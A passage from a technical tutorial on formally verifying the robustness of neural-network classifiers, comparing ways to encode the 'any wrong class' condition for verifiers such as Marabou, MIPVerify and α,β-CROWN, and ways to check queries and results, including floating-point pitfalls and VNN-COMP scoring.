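Vehicle writes the queries to separate files, along with a plan for working out from the answers whether the property holds. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) explain how it translates properties into queries in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. For a property of the form "for every x", Vehicle negates the body and searches for a counterexample. It pushes the "not" inwards until it reaches the comparisons, which turns "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)". Translating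 the ten properties of the ACAS Xu specification into 42 queries takes about half a second, far less time than solving them.

Vehicle's documentation page *Verifying a specification* lists constructs likely to increase the number of queries: an "if", an "and" inside a "for every" statement, and an "or" inside a "there exists" statement. The "and" is included because negating the "for every" statement turns it into an "or".

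The number of queries grows at a rate that depends on how the "or"s combine. Suppose a user has two networks with ten classes each and asks for an input that at least one of them misclassifies. The two "or"s merge into one, which gives 9 + 9 = 18 queries. If both networks must misclassify the same input, an "and" joins the two "or"s. Every wrong class of the first network then pairs with every wrong class of the second, which gives 9 · 9 = 81 queries. With 1,000 classes each, the two cases need 1,998 and 998,001 queries.

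In general, an "and" of p "or"s, each with m alternatives, becomes m^p queries. The relaxed top-k property of Afzal and colleagues, which has 3,024 alternatives, is an example. Daggitt and colleagues exclude this exponential growth from their analysis of translation time because, they argue, solving so many queries would take longer than generating them.

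## Asking one query for all wrong classes at once

With one query per wrong class, the verifier repeats work that it could share. A single query can instead cover all the wrong classes, joined by "or". The user can write the "or" as a constraint that the solver splits by itself, as a choice between binary variables, or as extra layers that reduce the whole condition to one output.

At ε = 0.1, h1 in the example network lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h2 between 0 and 0.3. This gives the following ranges for the margins:

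- y1 − y2 = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.5, from 0.2 to 1.2
- y1 − y3 = 2·h1 − 0.4, from 0.2 to 1.0

Both margins are always positive, so these ranges already prove robustness. The example is still a good test of the encodings, because this proof no longer works with some of them.

### A disjunction constraint in Marabou

Marabou's documentation shows how to write an "or" in Python with the function `addDisjunctionConstraint`. It takes a list of alternatives, each of which is itself a list of equations or inequalities. The outer list means "or" and each inner list means "and". The documented example is about input pixels, but the same function works on logits:

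```
from maraboupy import Marabou, MarabouCore

net = Marabou.read_onnx("classifier.onnx")
X = net.inputVars[0].flatten()
Y = net.outputVars[0].flatten()

for var, low, high in [(X[0], 0.8, 1.0), (X[1], 0.3, 0.5)]:
    net.setLowerBound(var, low)
    net.setUpperBound(var, high)

alternatives = []
for k in [1, 2]:                       # classes 2 and 3
    ineq = MarabouCore.Equation(MarabouCore.Equation.GE)
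    ineq.addAddend(1, Y[k])
    ineq.addAddend(-1, Y[0])
    ineq.setScalar(0)                  # Y[k] - Y[0] >= 0
    alternatives.append([ineq])

net.addDisjunctionConstraint(alternatives)
net.solve()
```

The square brackets in `append([ineq])` put each inequality in its own inner list. If both inequalities were in the same inner list, Marabou would search for an input where both wrong classes match or beat class 1.

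According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou propagates bounds through all the constraints before splitting the "or", and a constraint with only one remaining case becomes an ordinary linear one. In the example, the bounds exclude both alternatives, so no split is necessary. At ε = 0.2, bounds that are tight enough exclude class 2, which leaves only y3 ≥ y1.

If several alternatives remain, the search eventually has to split. Wu and colleagues explain that, for piecewise-linear constraints in general, Marabou looks at each stage for values that satisfy all the constraints, and splits one into cases only if it finds neither a solution nor a contradiction. Its default method, DeepSoI, sums the amounts by which the current values violate the piecewise-linear constraints and tries to reduce this total to zero. It then splits the constraint with the greatest effect on the total. DeepSoI covers all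 the piecewise-linear activation functions Marabou supports, but a disjunction isn't an activation function, so Marabou may use a different rule to decide when to split one.

The timing of the split on the "or" can make a large difference. Before that split, the linear constraints contain no useful output condition, because the "or" isn't convex. Splitting ReLUs at this stage helps only if it tightens the bounds enough to rule out one of the wrong classes. Once Marabou branches on class 3, the linear constraints include y3 ≥ y1, which can directly contradict the other constraints.

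Marabou also sets up its constraints so that splitting into cases only changes variable bounds. For a maximum y = max(x1, x2), it introduces a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2, both at least zero. The two cases are then a1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≤ 0. Similarly, the variables b2 = y2 − y1 and b3 = y3 − y1 turn the untargeted condition into "b2 ≥ 0 or b3 ≥ 0". Adding a new equation for each case would force Marabou's simplex engine to rebuild its table. Wu and colleagues found that using bounds instead cut the engine's running time by more than half.

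After Marabou splits the "or", each branch is a targeted search, as with one query per class. But the branches share the preprocessing and all the bounds computed before the split.

### Switching constraints on and off with binary variables

In a mixed-integer program, a binary variable, which must be 0 or 1, can switch a constraint on or off. For each wrong class k, introduce a binary variable δ_k and require

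y_c − y_k ≤ M_k(1 − δ_k),

where M_k is an upper bound on the margin over class k. If δ_k = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so class k has to match or beat the true class. If δ_k = 0, the constraint only says that the margin is at most M_k, which is true anyway. One more constraint makes sure that at least one δ_k is 1:

δ_2 + δ_3 ≥ 1 (in general, the sum over all wrong classes).

Optimisation textbooks call this a big-M encoding. Tjeng and colleagues encode the ReLUs in a similar way. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then h = ReLU(z) becomes

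h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 forces h = 0, and setting a = 1 forces h = z. The whole query is now one mixed-integer program.

The solver starts by letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this relaxation has no solution, neither does the query. If it has one with fractional values, the solver usually has to branch, which means setting one of the variables to 0 and then to 1. For a single ReLU, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, derive what remains after the relaxation: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and

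h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line that bounded the second ReLU in the earlier calculation at ε = 0.2.

The relaxation of the output condition is weaker. Take M_2 = 1.2 and M_3 = 1.0 from the ranges above. At the input (0.8, 0.5), class 1 leads class 2 by 0.6 and class 3 by 0.2, so this is not an adversarial example. With δ_2 = 0.4 and δ_3 = 0.6, the constraints allow margins of up to

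- 1.2 · 0.6 = 0.72 over class 2
- 1.0 · 0.4 = 0.4 over class 3

Both real margins are smaller, and the two δ add up to 1, so the input satisfies the relaxation even though neither inequality is fully enforced. The solver then has to branch on δ_2. Setting δ_2 = 1 requires class 2 to match or beat class 1, which no input in the ball achieves. Setting δ_2 = 0 forces δ_3 = 1, and class 3 can't match class 1 either. The solver therefore needs two further linear programs to prove that the query is unsatisfiable.

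### What happens if M is too small or too large

If M_k is too small, the constraint excludes valid inputs even when it is supposed to be off. Suppose a user searches at ε = 0.2 and sets M_2 to 0.2. The network assigns every adversarial example in this ball to class 3, and at each one the score for class 1 is at least 0.3 higher than the score for class 2. The constraint for class 2 excludes them all, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for a network that isn't robust.

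A very large M_k is logically correct, but it makes the relaxation almost useless and can cause numerical errors. Solvers accept binary variables that are only approximately 0 or 1. Gurobi's default tolerance is 0.00001, so it can accept δ_3 = 0.99999 as 1. With M_3 = 100,000, the constraint then allows a margin of up to 1 over class 3, so the solver could report the centre of the ball, which has a margin of 0.6, as an adversarial example.

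Bunel and colleagues encountered this kind of error when they compared four mixed-integer variants on a set of collision-detection problems. Three variants checked whether the network's output could reach zero or below, and stopped at the first solution. These variants sometimes returned false counterexamples, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the large constants in the big-M encoding. The fourth minimised the output instead of stopping at zero, and gave the correct answer on every problem.

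An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues suggests how much tight constants can speed up a solver. In their ReLU encoding, the bounds l and u can have very different sizes. When they replaced these bounds with −M and M, where M is the larger absolute value of the two, the solver's average time per image rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds, not counting the time to compute the bounds. These constants belong to the ReLUs, so the slowdown doesn't measure the effect of a loose M_k in the output condition, which has far fewer constraints.

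### MIPVerify's maximum

MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, states the untargeted condition through the largest wrong logit: the true class loses if y_c is below it. Binary variables select which wrong logit is the largest. For the example, let m = max(y2, y3). Interval bounds put y2 between −0.5 and 0.1, and y3 between −0.3 and 0.1. The constraints are

- m ≥ y2 and m ≥ y3
- m ≤ y2 + 0.6(1 − a2)
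- m ≤ y3 + 0.4(1 − a3)
- a2 + a3 = 1, with both equal to 0 or 1

and the output condition is y1 ≤ m. (Tjeng and colleagues write it as a strict inequality.) The constant for each class is the highest value that any other wrong logit can reach, minus the lowest value of its own. For class 2 this is 0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.6.

At the input (0.8, 0.5), the relaxed constraints allow m to reach at most 0.18, while y1 is 0.3, so this input no longer satisfies the relaxation. If the linear program includes the inputs x1 and x2, and not just the ranges of h1 and h2, the relaxation has no solution anywhere in the ball, so the solver finishes without branching.

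The improvement comes from the smaller constants. In a counterexample, y1 is no higher than the largest wrong logit, which is at most 0.1. Class 2 can therefore trail class 1 by at most 0.6, and class 3 by at most 0.4. The constants 1.2 and 1.0 also allow for inputs that class 1 wins easily, which are not counterexamples. Setting M_2 = 0.6 and M_3 = 0.4 in the simpler encoding makes it just as strong here. In general, the smaller of the two constants is safe to use for each class.

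Using the maximum also makes it possible to leave out some classes. Tjeng and colleagues prove that a value can be dropped from a maximum if its upper bound is no higher than another value's lower bound. A wrong class can therefore be dropped even if it sometimes beats the true class, as long as another wrong class always scores at least as high. In the example, they also compare with the true class, which eliminates both wrong classes and leaves nothing to solve.

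They report how many of the nine wrong classes drop out on average for digit classifiers at ε = 0.1:

| Network | Training | Classes dropped | ReLUs that may switch | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, 48,064 ReLUs | certified | 6.87 | 312 | 46.33 |
| Small convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | certified | 6.57 | 121 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | adversarial | 3.14 | 546 | 135.74 |
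| Two layers of 200 ReLUs | adversarial | 4.77 | 55 | 3.69 |
| One layer of 500 ReLUs | certified | 0.00 | 298 | 312.43 |

"Certified" training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error within the ball. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that verification time depends more on the number of classes left and the number of ReLUs that may switch than on the total number of ReLUs. Tight bounds reduce both of the first two numbers, so their effects are hard to separate with only five networks. The large convolutional network and the network with a single layer of 500 have similar numbers of ReLUs that may switch, but the single-layer network, where no class was eliminated, took almost seven times as long. This suggests that the number of classes left has a separate effect, though the two networks differ in many other ways.

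MIPVerify can also search for an input that the network assigns to any class in a chosen set of wrong classes, which is useful when some errors are harmless. A targeted search is the special case where the set has one class.

Stronger encodings of the maximum exist. The ReLU encoding of Tjeng and colleagues leaves the smallest convex region when only the bounds on z are used. But z is a weighted sum of earlier values, and extra constraints that use this can tighten the encoding. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give a general way to construct "sharp" encodings for the maximum of several linear functions. The relaxation of a sharp encoding is the smallest convex region that contains all the real solutions, so minimising a linear expression over it gives the same result as minimising over the real solutions.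 In the example, a sharp encoding of m over the ranges of h1 and h2 would therefore recover the exact smallest value of y1 − m, 0.2, without branching. Anderson and colleagues report substantially shorter solving times on image classifiers.

### A maximum built from extra layers

The user can also compute the output condition inside the network, with extra layers. Bunel and colleagues use this to put every verification problem into one standard form, in which the network has a single output and the question is whether it can be zero or negative. For robustness, the output is the smallest margin,

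y_c − (largest wrong logit).

They point out that the standard form doesn't make the problem easier to solve. It does let one procedure handle properties with several "or"s, which earlier work had split into separate queries.

The extra layers need a maximum. Some verifiers support maximum units directly, because many image networks use them for pooling. For the rest, a ReLU is enough:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

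Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use this identity to turn an "or" of "and"s into a single number by taking the smallest difference within each alternative and then the largest of those values. The number is at least zero exactly when the condition holds. The extra layers have fixed, untrained weights that compute the condition exactly, including ties.

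Bunel and colleagues replace b by ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is a lower bound on b. The additional ReLU is always active, so the value is still b, but b can now pass through a layer made up entirely of ReLUs. For more than two values, they take maxima in pairs, round by round, until one value remains. Nine wrong classes need eight pairwise maxima in four rounds, and 999 wrong classes need 998 in ten rounds.

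The construction is exact, but a verifier that relaxes the new ReLUs can lose precision. In the example, the largest wrong logit is

y3 + ReLU(y2 − y3).

Suppose the verifier uses only the ranges of h1 and h2. The difference y2 − y3 = h1 + 2·h2 − 0.9 lies between −0.6 and 0.4, so the relaxation replaces the ReLU by the upper bound

ReLU(y2 − y3) ≤ 0.4(y2 − y3 + 0.6).

The largest wrong logit is then at most 0.4·y2 + 0.6·y3 + 0.24, and the lead of class 1 is at least

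0.4(y1 − y2) + 0.6(y1 − y3) − 0.24 ≥ 0.4 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04.

Taken separately, the two margins were each at least 0.2, but the combined bound is negative, so the verifier can no longer prove robustness. The 0.24 is the straight line's error at y2 = y3, where the ReLU outputs zero.

Splitting the new ReLU restores the lost precision. If y2 ≥ y3, the lead is y1 − y2, and otherwise it is y1 − y3. Both are at least 0.2. But this splits the query into one case per wrong class, which the extra layers were meant to avoid.

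A verifier that expresses its bounds in terms of x1 and x2 proves a lead of at least 0.08 without splitting, because it can use the fact that h1 is lowest at (0.8, 0.5) and h2 is highest at (1.0, 0.5), so these two worst cases never occur together. Relaxing MIPVerify's maximum gives the same two numbers, −0.04 and 0.08.

The loss depends on how the verifier relaxes the maximum. Planet, an early verifier that supports maximum units directly, bounds the maximum by adding up how far each value is above its lower bound, then adding the highest of the lower bounds. Bunel and colleagues give the formula, and in the example it yields

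(y2 + 0.5) + (y3 + 0.3) − 0.3 = y2 + y3 + 0.5,

so the lead is only known to be at least −0.4.

A newer bound avoids the problem. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, look at the value with the highest upper bound u_i and the runner-up with upper bound u_j. Unless the first value is certain to be the largest, their upper bound on the maximum is

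u_j + (u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i),

where x_i is the first value and l_i its lower bound. The result is never higher than u_i. In the example, both wrong logits have an upper bound of 0.1, so the maximum is at most 0.1. Since y1 is at least 0.3, the lead is at least 0.2, as with separate margins.

This works in general if the user takes the maximum of the differences y_k − y_c instead of the wrong logits. The bound on the maximum is then no worse than the worst bound on a single difference. On networks with pooling layers, Xiao and colleagues' method certified radii up to 110.60% larger than one earlier tool and up to 39.94% larger than the best-performing competitor on that measure. These improvements come from maxima inside the network, not in the output condition.

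### A sum of ReLUs

There is an even simpler way to get a single output. Add up the leads of all the wrong classes that beat the true class:

s = ReLU(y_2 − y_c) + ReLU(y_3 − y_c) + ...

Each term is positive if its class scores higher than c and zero otherwise, so the sum is positive exactly when at least one wrong class scores higher than c. Afzal and colleagues prove this equivalence for any "or" of strict inequalities. The encoding needs one layer of K − 1 ReLUs for K classes.

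In the example, y2 − y1 and y3 − y1 are both at most −0.2, so both ReLUs output zero throughout the ball, and the verifier proves s = 0 from the ranges of h1 and h2 alone. The sum keeps the precision of the separate margins because each ReLU takes only one of them as input.

This holds only if the verifier computes good bounds on the inputs of the new ReLUs. If it can't rule out that y_k − y_c is positive, its relaxation allows a positive value for that ReLU almost everywhere, and the upper bound on s will be above zero. Some verifiers use interval bounds for the inner layers and save their best method for the final output. At ε = 0.2, the interval for y2 − y1 is from −1.3 to 0.2, although a better method shows that it never exceeds −0.1. With the interval, the relaxed ReLU can still reach

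(0.2/1.5) · (−0.1 + 1.3) = 0.16,

so the verifier fails to rule out class 2.

A tie gives s = 0, so the query "s > 0" doesn't count ties as adversarial examples. At ε = 0.15, where the nearest adversarial example is a tie, this query is unsatisfiable. The condition "s ≥ 0" is useless because it always holds. If the verifier accepts only non-strict inequalities, the user has to choose a small threshold, such as s ≥ 0.0001, and a proof then doesn't rule out a wrong class winning by less than that.

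The sum also causes trouble for gradient attacks. Wherever the classifier is right and no class is tied with c, every term is zero and stays zero under small changes, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts at the centre has no direction to follow. With the maximum, the objective near the centre of the example would be y3 − y1 = 0.4 − 2(x1 − x2). Following its gradient lowers x1 and raises x2, which at ε = 0.2 leads to the adversarial example (0.7, 0.6). Users who choose the sum should run the attack on the original network and use the extended one only for the proof.

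### Nested conditions

The plain sum doesn't work when a condition mixes "and" with "or". An "or" of strict inequalities is true when the sum is positive. An "and" of non-strict inequalities, such as L_1 ≤ 0 and L_2 ≤ 0, is true only when the sum ReLU(L_1) + ReLU(L_2) is zero, so the output of one encoding can't serve directly as the input of the other.

Afzal and colleagues solve this by reversing the sign between levels and adding a small tolerance η. Their idea comes from the translation of 3-SAT into a network by Katz and colleagues. Every part of the condition gets a number v. For an "and", v ≤ η stands for true, and for an "or", v ≥ η does. The numbers are computed from the inside out:

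- An inequality L ≤ 0 gets L + η inside an "or" and −L + η inside an "and".
- An "and" of n parts gets the sum of ReLU(η(1 + 1/n) − v_i) over its parts.
- An "or" gets the sum of ReLU(2η − v_i) over its parts.

A true condition always produces the number for "true". If every part of an "and" is true, each v_i is at least η, so each term is at most η/n and the sum is at most η, as required. If some part of an "or" is true, its v_i is at most η, so its term alone is at least η.

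The reverse can fail. Written this way, the untargeted condition for the example network is

ReLU(η − (y1 − y2)) + ReLU(η − (y1 − y3)) ≥ η.

If class 1 leads both wrong classes by η/2, the two terms add up to η, and the verifier accepts as a counterexample an input that the network classifies correctly. A "satisfiable" result may therefore be slightly wrong, although an "unsatisfiable" result is reliable. For conditions that are an "or" of "and"s or an "and" of "or"s, Afzal and colleagues bound the error by 2η in each inequality. They set η to 0.0001 and found no incorrect counterexamples in their experiments. A smaller η would reduce the possible error, but η has to stay above the solver's numerical precision.

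The number of extra ReLUs grows only linearly with the size of the condition. The relaxed top-k property needs 46 ReLUs, one for each inequality, and 3 more to join the groups, in two layers. The exact construction with maxima and minima needs 45 ReLUs (not counting those that only pass values along), but it needs seven layers. Afzal and colleagues give up exactness to get a shallower network. Like the plain sum, their output is flat wherever every inequality inside the "or"s fails by more than η, so gradient attacks can get stuck there too.

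### What the experiments show about extra layers

Afzal and colleagues ran 8,870 benchmarks on VNN-COMP networks with up to 138 million parameters. They apparently counted each property and threshold separately, since the descriptions of the four datasets add up to only 458 combinations of a network and a query file.

The properties concern confidence and top-k predictions. They include relaxed robustness, which ignores low-confidence misclassifications; "strong" robustness, which also requires the confidence in the correct class to stay above a threshold; and smoothness, which limits how much this confidence may change. None of the tests compares the encodings on plain untargeted robustness, where the condition is a single "or".

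Afzal and colleagues compared the extra layers with a direct encoding by giving Marabou the same properties in both forms. Marabou timed out less often with the layers. α,β-CROWN with the layers did better than Marabou with either encoding, but this advantage also reflects α,β-CROWN's faster methods. The comparison of Marabou with itself is more informative because it changes only the encoding, though it covers just three fully connected digit classifiers with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs.

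The results on colour images are less favourable. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on 305 benchmarks from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. The top-k properties here cover the top two classes.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 72.13% | 14.43% | 13.44% |
| Top-k | 45.20% | 13.48% | 41.32% |
| Relaxed top-k | 51.48% | 9.18% | 39.34% |

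Relaxed top-k robustness is weaker than standard robustness because it holds whenever the top class never changes. α,β-CROWN proved standard robustness on 72.13% of the 305 benchmarks, so the relaxed property must hold on all of those. However, α,β-CROWN proved the relaxed property on only 51.48% of the 305. On at least 63 benchmarks, it timed out on a property that follows from one it had already proved. On the digit classifiers, the proportion proved rose from 70% for the standard property to 82.22% for the relaxed one, as expected for a weaker property.

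Afzal and colleagues suggest that the nested "and" of "or"s makes the relaxed property harder. Nesting can't be the only reason, because top-k robustness for a fixed k is a plain "or" of 16 inequalities and timed out even more often. The extra layers may also contribute, since loose bounds on their ReLUs force more splits, but the properties differ too, so we can't tell from this experiment. When one property implies a weaker one, it makes sense to try the stronger, simpler query first.

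### Choosing an encoding

The table compares the encodings on the example at ε = 0.1, before any case split. "Ranges only" means the verifier uses only the ranges of h1 and h2. "With inputs" means it also uses how h1 and h2 depend on x1 and x2.

| Encoding | What the tool must accept | Added for K classes | Ranges only | With inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction constraint | an "or" between inequalities | nothing | proved | proved |
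| Big-M with 1.2 and 1.0 | binary variables | K − 1 binary variables | undecided | undecided |
| MIPVerify's maximum | binary variables | K − 1 binary variables | undecided | proved |
| Maximum built from ReLUs | one inequality | K − 2 ReLUs in several layers | undecided | proved |
| Sum of ReLUs | one strict inequality | K − 1 ReLUs in one layer | proved | proved |

If the verifier accepts an "or", the disjunction constraint is the obvious choice. It is exact, includes ties, and still lets the verifier bound each margin separately. The user also doesn't have to change the model or supply constants.

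With a mixed-integer solver, the binary variables are unavoidable, and most of the benefit comes from good bounds. Computing bounds on the margins first lets the user drop every class the bounds rule out and use the tightest valid constants for the rest.

The extra layers are for verifiers that accept only one inequality on the output. The sum of ReLUs is better for proofs because it keeps the margins separate, while the maximum is better for finding counterexamples and measuring how close the classifier comes to an error, because its value is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. If the tool supports maximum units with a tight relaxation, applying one to the differences y_k − y_c gives both advantages.

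## Checking that the query and its answer mean what was intended

A small mistake in writing a query can make the verifier check a different property from the one intended. Some mistakes cause false alarms, which are easy to expose because the verifier returns an input that can be checked. Others produce false proofs of robustness, which take deliberate tests to find.

### When the answer is "satisfiable"

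The user should recompute the logits by running the returned input through the model that will be deployed, with its real preprocessing. The output values that the verifier reports are not reliable enough to use instead. Kaulen and colleagues report that some tools in VNN-COMP 2025 omitted these values or gave values that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX models. The organisers therefore discarded all reported outputs and kept only the inputs.

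The recomputed logits should put the input in a class other than c, or in class k if the query used the top-class condition. The input also has to lie in the ball and in the valid range. An input outside the valid range shows that the clip was forgotten. In the example at ε = 0.2, the verifier might return (0.7, 0.6), which passes both checks.

Rounding can make even this simple check go wrong. In double precision, 0.9 − 0.7 is slightly above 0.2, so a script that tests |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε will reject this input. It is better to compare the input with the bounds written in the query.

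If the input satisfies the query on the exported file but the deployed model still classifies it correctly, the two models probably differ, for example in normalisation or pixel order. Saving the input as an ordinary image can also undo the misclassification, because rounding to 256 brightness levels moves a pixel by up to 1/510, or about 0.002. This rounding may also push the input out of the ball.

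### When the answer is "unsatisfiable"

When a query is unsatisfiable, there is no input to run through the network, and a proof certificate confirms only that the query as written has no solution. The user still has to check whether the query could have been satisfied at all.

One test is to delete the output condition. Any input in the box then satisfies the query, so the query should be satisfiable. If it isn't, the input constraints contradict each other, perhaps because the user swapped a lower and an upper bound.

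Another check is to enlarge ε until the box includes an input that the network is known to put in a wrong class. In the example with ε = 0.1, (0.7, 0.6) is such an input, and the query must become satisfiable when ε is raised to 0.2. For a real classifier, any image that the network puts in another class can be used, even one that looks nothing like the centre, but the box may then be so large that the verifier times out.

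It is quicker to set each input's lower and upper bounds to the same value, which shrinks the box to a single point. The query must then be unsatisfiable at the centre and satisfiable at a known misclassified input. The best inputs for testing class k are those where class k scores highest and the true class second, because only the inequality for class k can then satisfy the "or". In the example, (1.0, 0.7) tests class 2, with logits (0.3, 0.5, 0.1), and (0.7, 0.6) tests class 3. A full test needs one input for each wrong class.

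The user can also compare the single query with the per-class queries. The single query must be satisfiable exactly when at least one per-class query is. At ε = 0.2, the query for class 3 is satisfiable, so the single query must be too. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions share, such as a wrong ε or a missing normalisation step.

### Writing "and" instead of "or"

The most misleading mistake is to join the untargeted inequalities with "and". In VNN-LIB this takes only two separate assertions where there should be one:

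```
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
(assert (>= Y_2 Y_0))
```

The query now requires both wrong classes to score at least as high as class 1 at the same input. At ε = 0.2 it is unsatisfiable, because class 2 scores at least 0.1 below class 1 everywhere in the ball. The network therefore looks robust, although (0.7, 0.6) is an adversarial example.

The verifier answers the query correctly, and the query passes some of the tests. It becomes satisfiable without the output condition, as it should, and also once the user raises ε to 0.275, where all three logits are 0.2 at the input (0.875, 0.675). A binary search would therefore return 0.275 as the smallest ε with an adversarial example, but the correct value is 0.15. The test at the single point (0.7, 0.6) exposes the mistake in the query, and so does the comparison with the per-class queries.

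This error makes more images falsely appear robust as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, the "and" requires the true class to score no higher than any of the nine others. An input close to a correctly classified image will rarely meet this condition, so almost every image will appear robust. A gradient attack that succeeds on some of these "robust" images is a clear sign that the query is wrong.

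### Other mistakes and how they show

The table shows what a correct verifier reports for the example after each of several mistakes. In the last row, the user takes (0.7, 0.6) as the centre and gives class 1 as its true class.

| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | |
| "and" instead of "or" | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | (0.7, 0.6) does not satisfy the query |
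| Class 3 left out | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | (0.7, 0.6) does not satisfy the query |
| Lower and upper bounds swapped | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | still unsatisfiable without the output condition |
| Inequalities reversed | satisfiable | satisfiable | the centre satisfies the query |
| Y_1 used for the true class | satisfiable | satisfiable | the centre satisfies the query |
| Centre already misclassified | satisfiable | satisfiable | still satisfiable at ε = 0 |

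Each incorrect query gives the same verdict at both radii, while the correct query gives a different verdict at each. A small network with known, different verdicts at two radii is therefore a good test for a script that writes queries.

A wrong class index can produce a false counterexample or a false proof. Someone who counts from one will write Y_1 for class 1, and the query then treats class 2 as the true class. The centre satisfies this query immediately, because Y_0 is larger than Y_1 there. In a targeted search for class 3, writing Y_1 instead of Y_2 gives a false proof at ε = 0.2, because the query tests for class 2.

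If the network misclassifies the centre, the verifier correctly returns "satisfiable", but the result reflects the classifier's accuracy, not its robustness. Running the network on the centre first avoids this. Some definitions, including the one Szász and colleagues use, take c from the network's prediction instead of the label. The verifier can then prove robustness around a misclassified centre, which means that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

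### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The answer to a correct query can still be wrong for the deployed network, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs with rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ignoring rounding makes verification unsound in practice. For a pretrained network, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

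More careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not fully solve the problem. Szász and colleagues point out that many verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but only to bound the exact real-valued output. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, so its output also depends on the order of its additions. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so evaluating from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order between runs.

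Szász and colleagues used this to hide backdoors in networks. These backdoors detect the precision or the order of operations and change the network's behaviour only in the environment the attacker has chosen. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of these deployed networks. Because the networks were malicious by design, the experiment doesn't measure how often the verdict changes for an ordinary network. For an ordinary network, rounding is most likely to matter when the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero.

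A user can allow for small errors by making the output condition easier to satisfy:

y_k ≥ y_c − 0.001.

"Unsatisfiable" then proves that the true class leads by more than 0.001 in exact arithmetic, so rounding can't change the class if it changes the margin by less than that. In the example at ε = 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.2, so the query is still unsatisfiable. A guaranteed bound on the rounding error is hard to find for a large network.

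Later work analyses the rounded computation itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers certificates for networks executed in floating point. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without added models of library functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but left 750 tasks undecided. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones, all reports of violations that did not exist. Precise floating-point reasoning is evidently still hard to scale.

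VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption of exact arithmetic explicit with its `real` type. Roy and colleagues require a query that uses this type to use it throughout, which prevents accidental mixing of exact and floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point type still leaves some ambiguity because ONNX has no formal semantics of its own, so they recommend recording the ONNX version along with the VNN-LIB version.

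### How VNN-COMP settles disagreements

The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance. When tools disagreed in 2025, the organisers ran the reported counterexample in ONNX Runtime and accepted it only if the result violated the property. A wrong answer lost 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earned, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" could still earn points if no tool found a valid counterexample.

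The replay turned out to depend on the hardware. The same input sometimes violated the property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published a second set of results, in which a counterexample could miss the specification by up to 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
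|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

A more lenient rule produces more errors because, when the organisers accept a counterexample, every "unsatisfiable" answer to the same instance counts as wrong. The tools' counts of correct "unsatisfiable" results fell by exactly as much as their errors rose, and their "satisfiable" counts did not change.

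SobolBox accounts for most of the errors under both rules. It samples the network's outputs and reports "unsatisfiable" if the observed range contains no violation, a method its developer calls unsound.

A tolerance can also make a correct proof count as an error. At ε = 0.1499999, class 1 in the example leads class 3 by at least 0.0000004, so the network is robust. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the outputs, the input (0.7500001, 0.5499999) would still count as a counterexample.

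To address this, the 2026 rules now require inputs to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run them in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, as Ladner and colleagues explain. A counterexample whose outputs miss the specification by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise a tool that answered "unsatisfiable".

The main track in 2026 had 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, 955 of them from a new tool called Agate. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples Agate returned. The total therefore mixes wrong verdicts with badly recorded inputs and does not measure how often verifiers give false proofs.

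### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

Agreement between tools is weak evidence when none of them can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every instance of a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image network, as proved. No other tool could find a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

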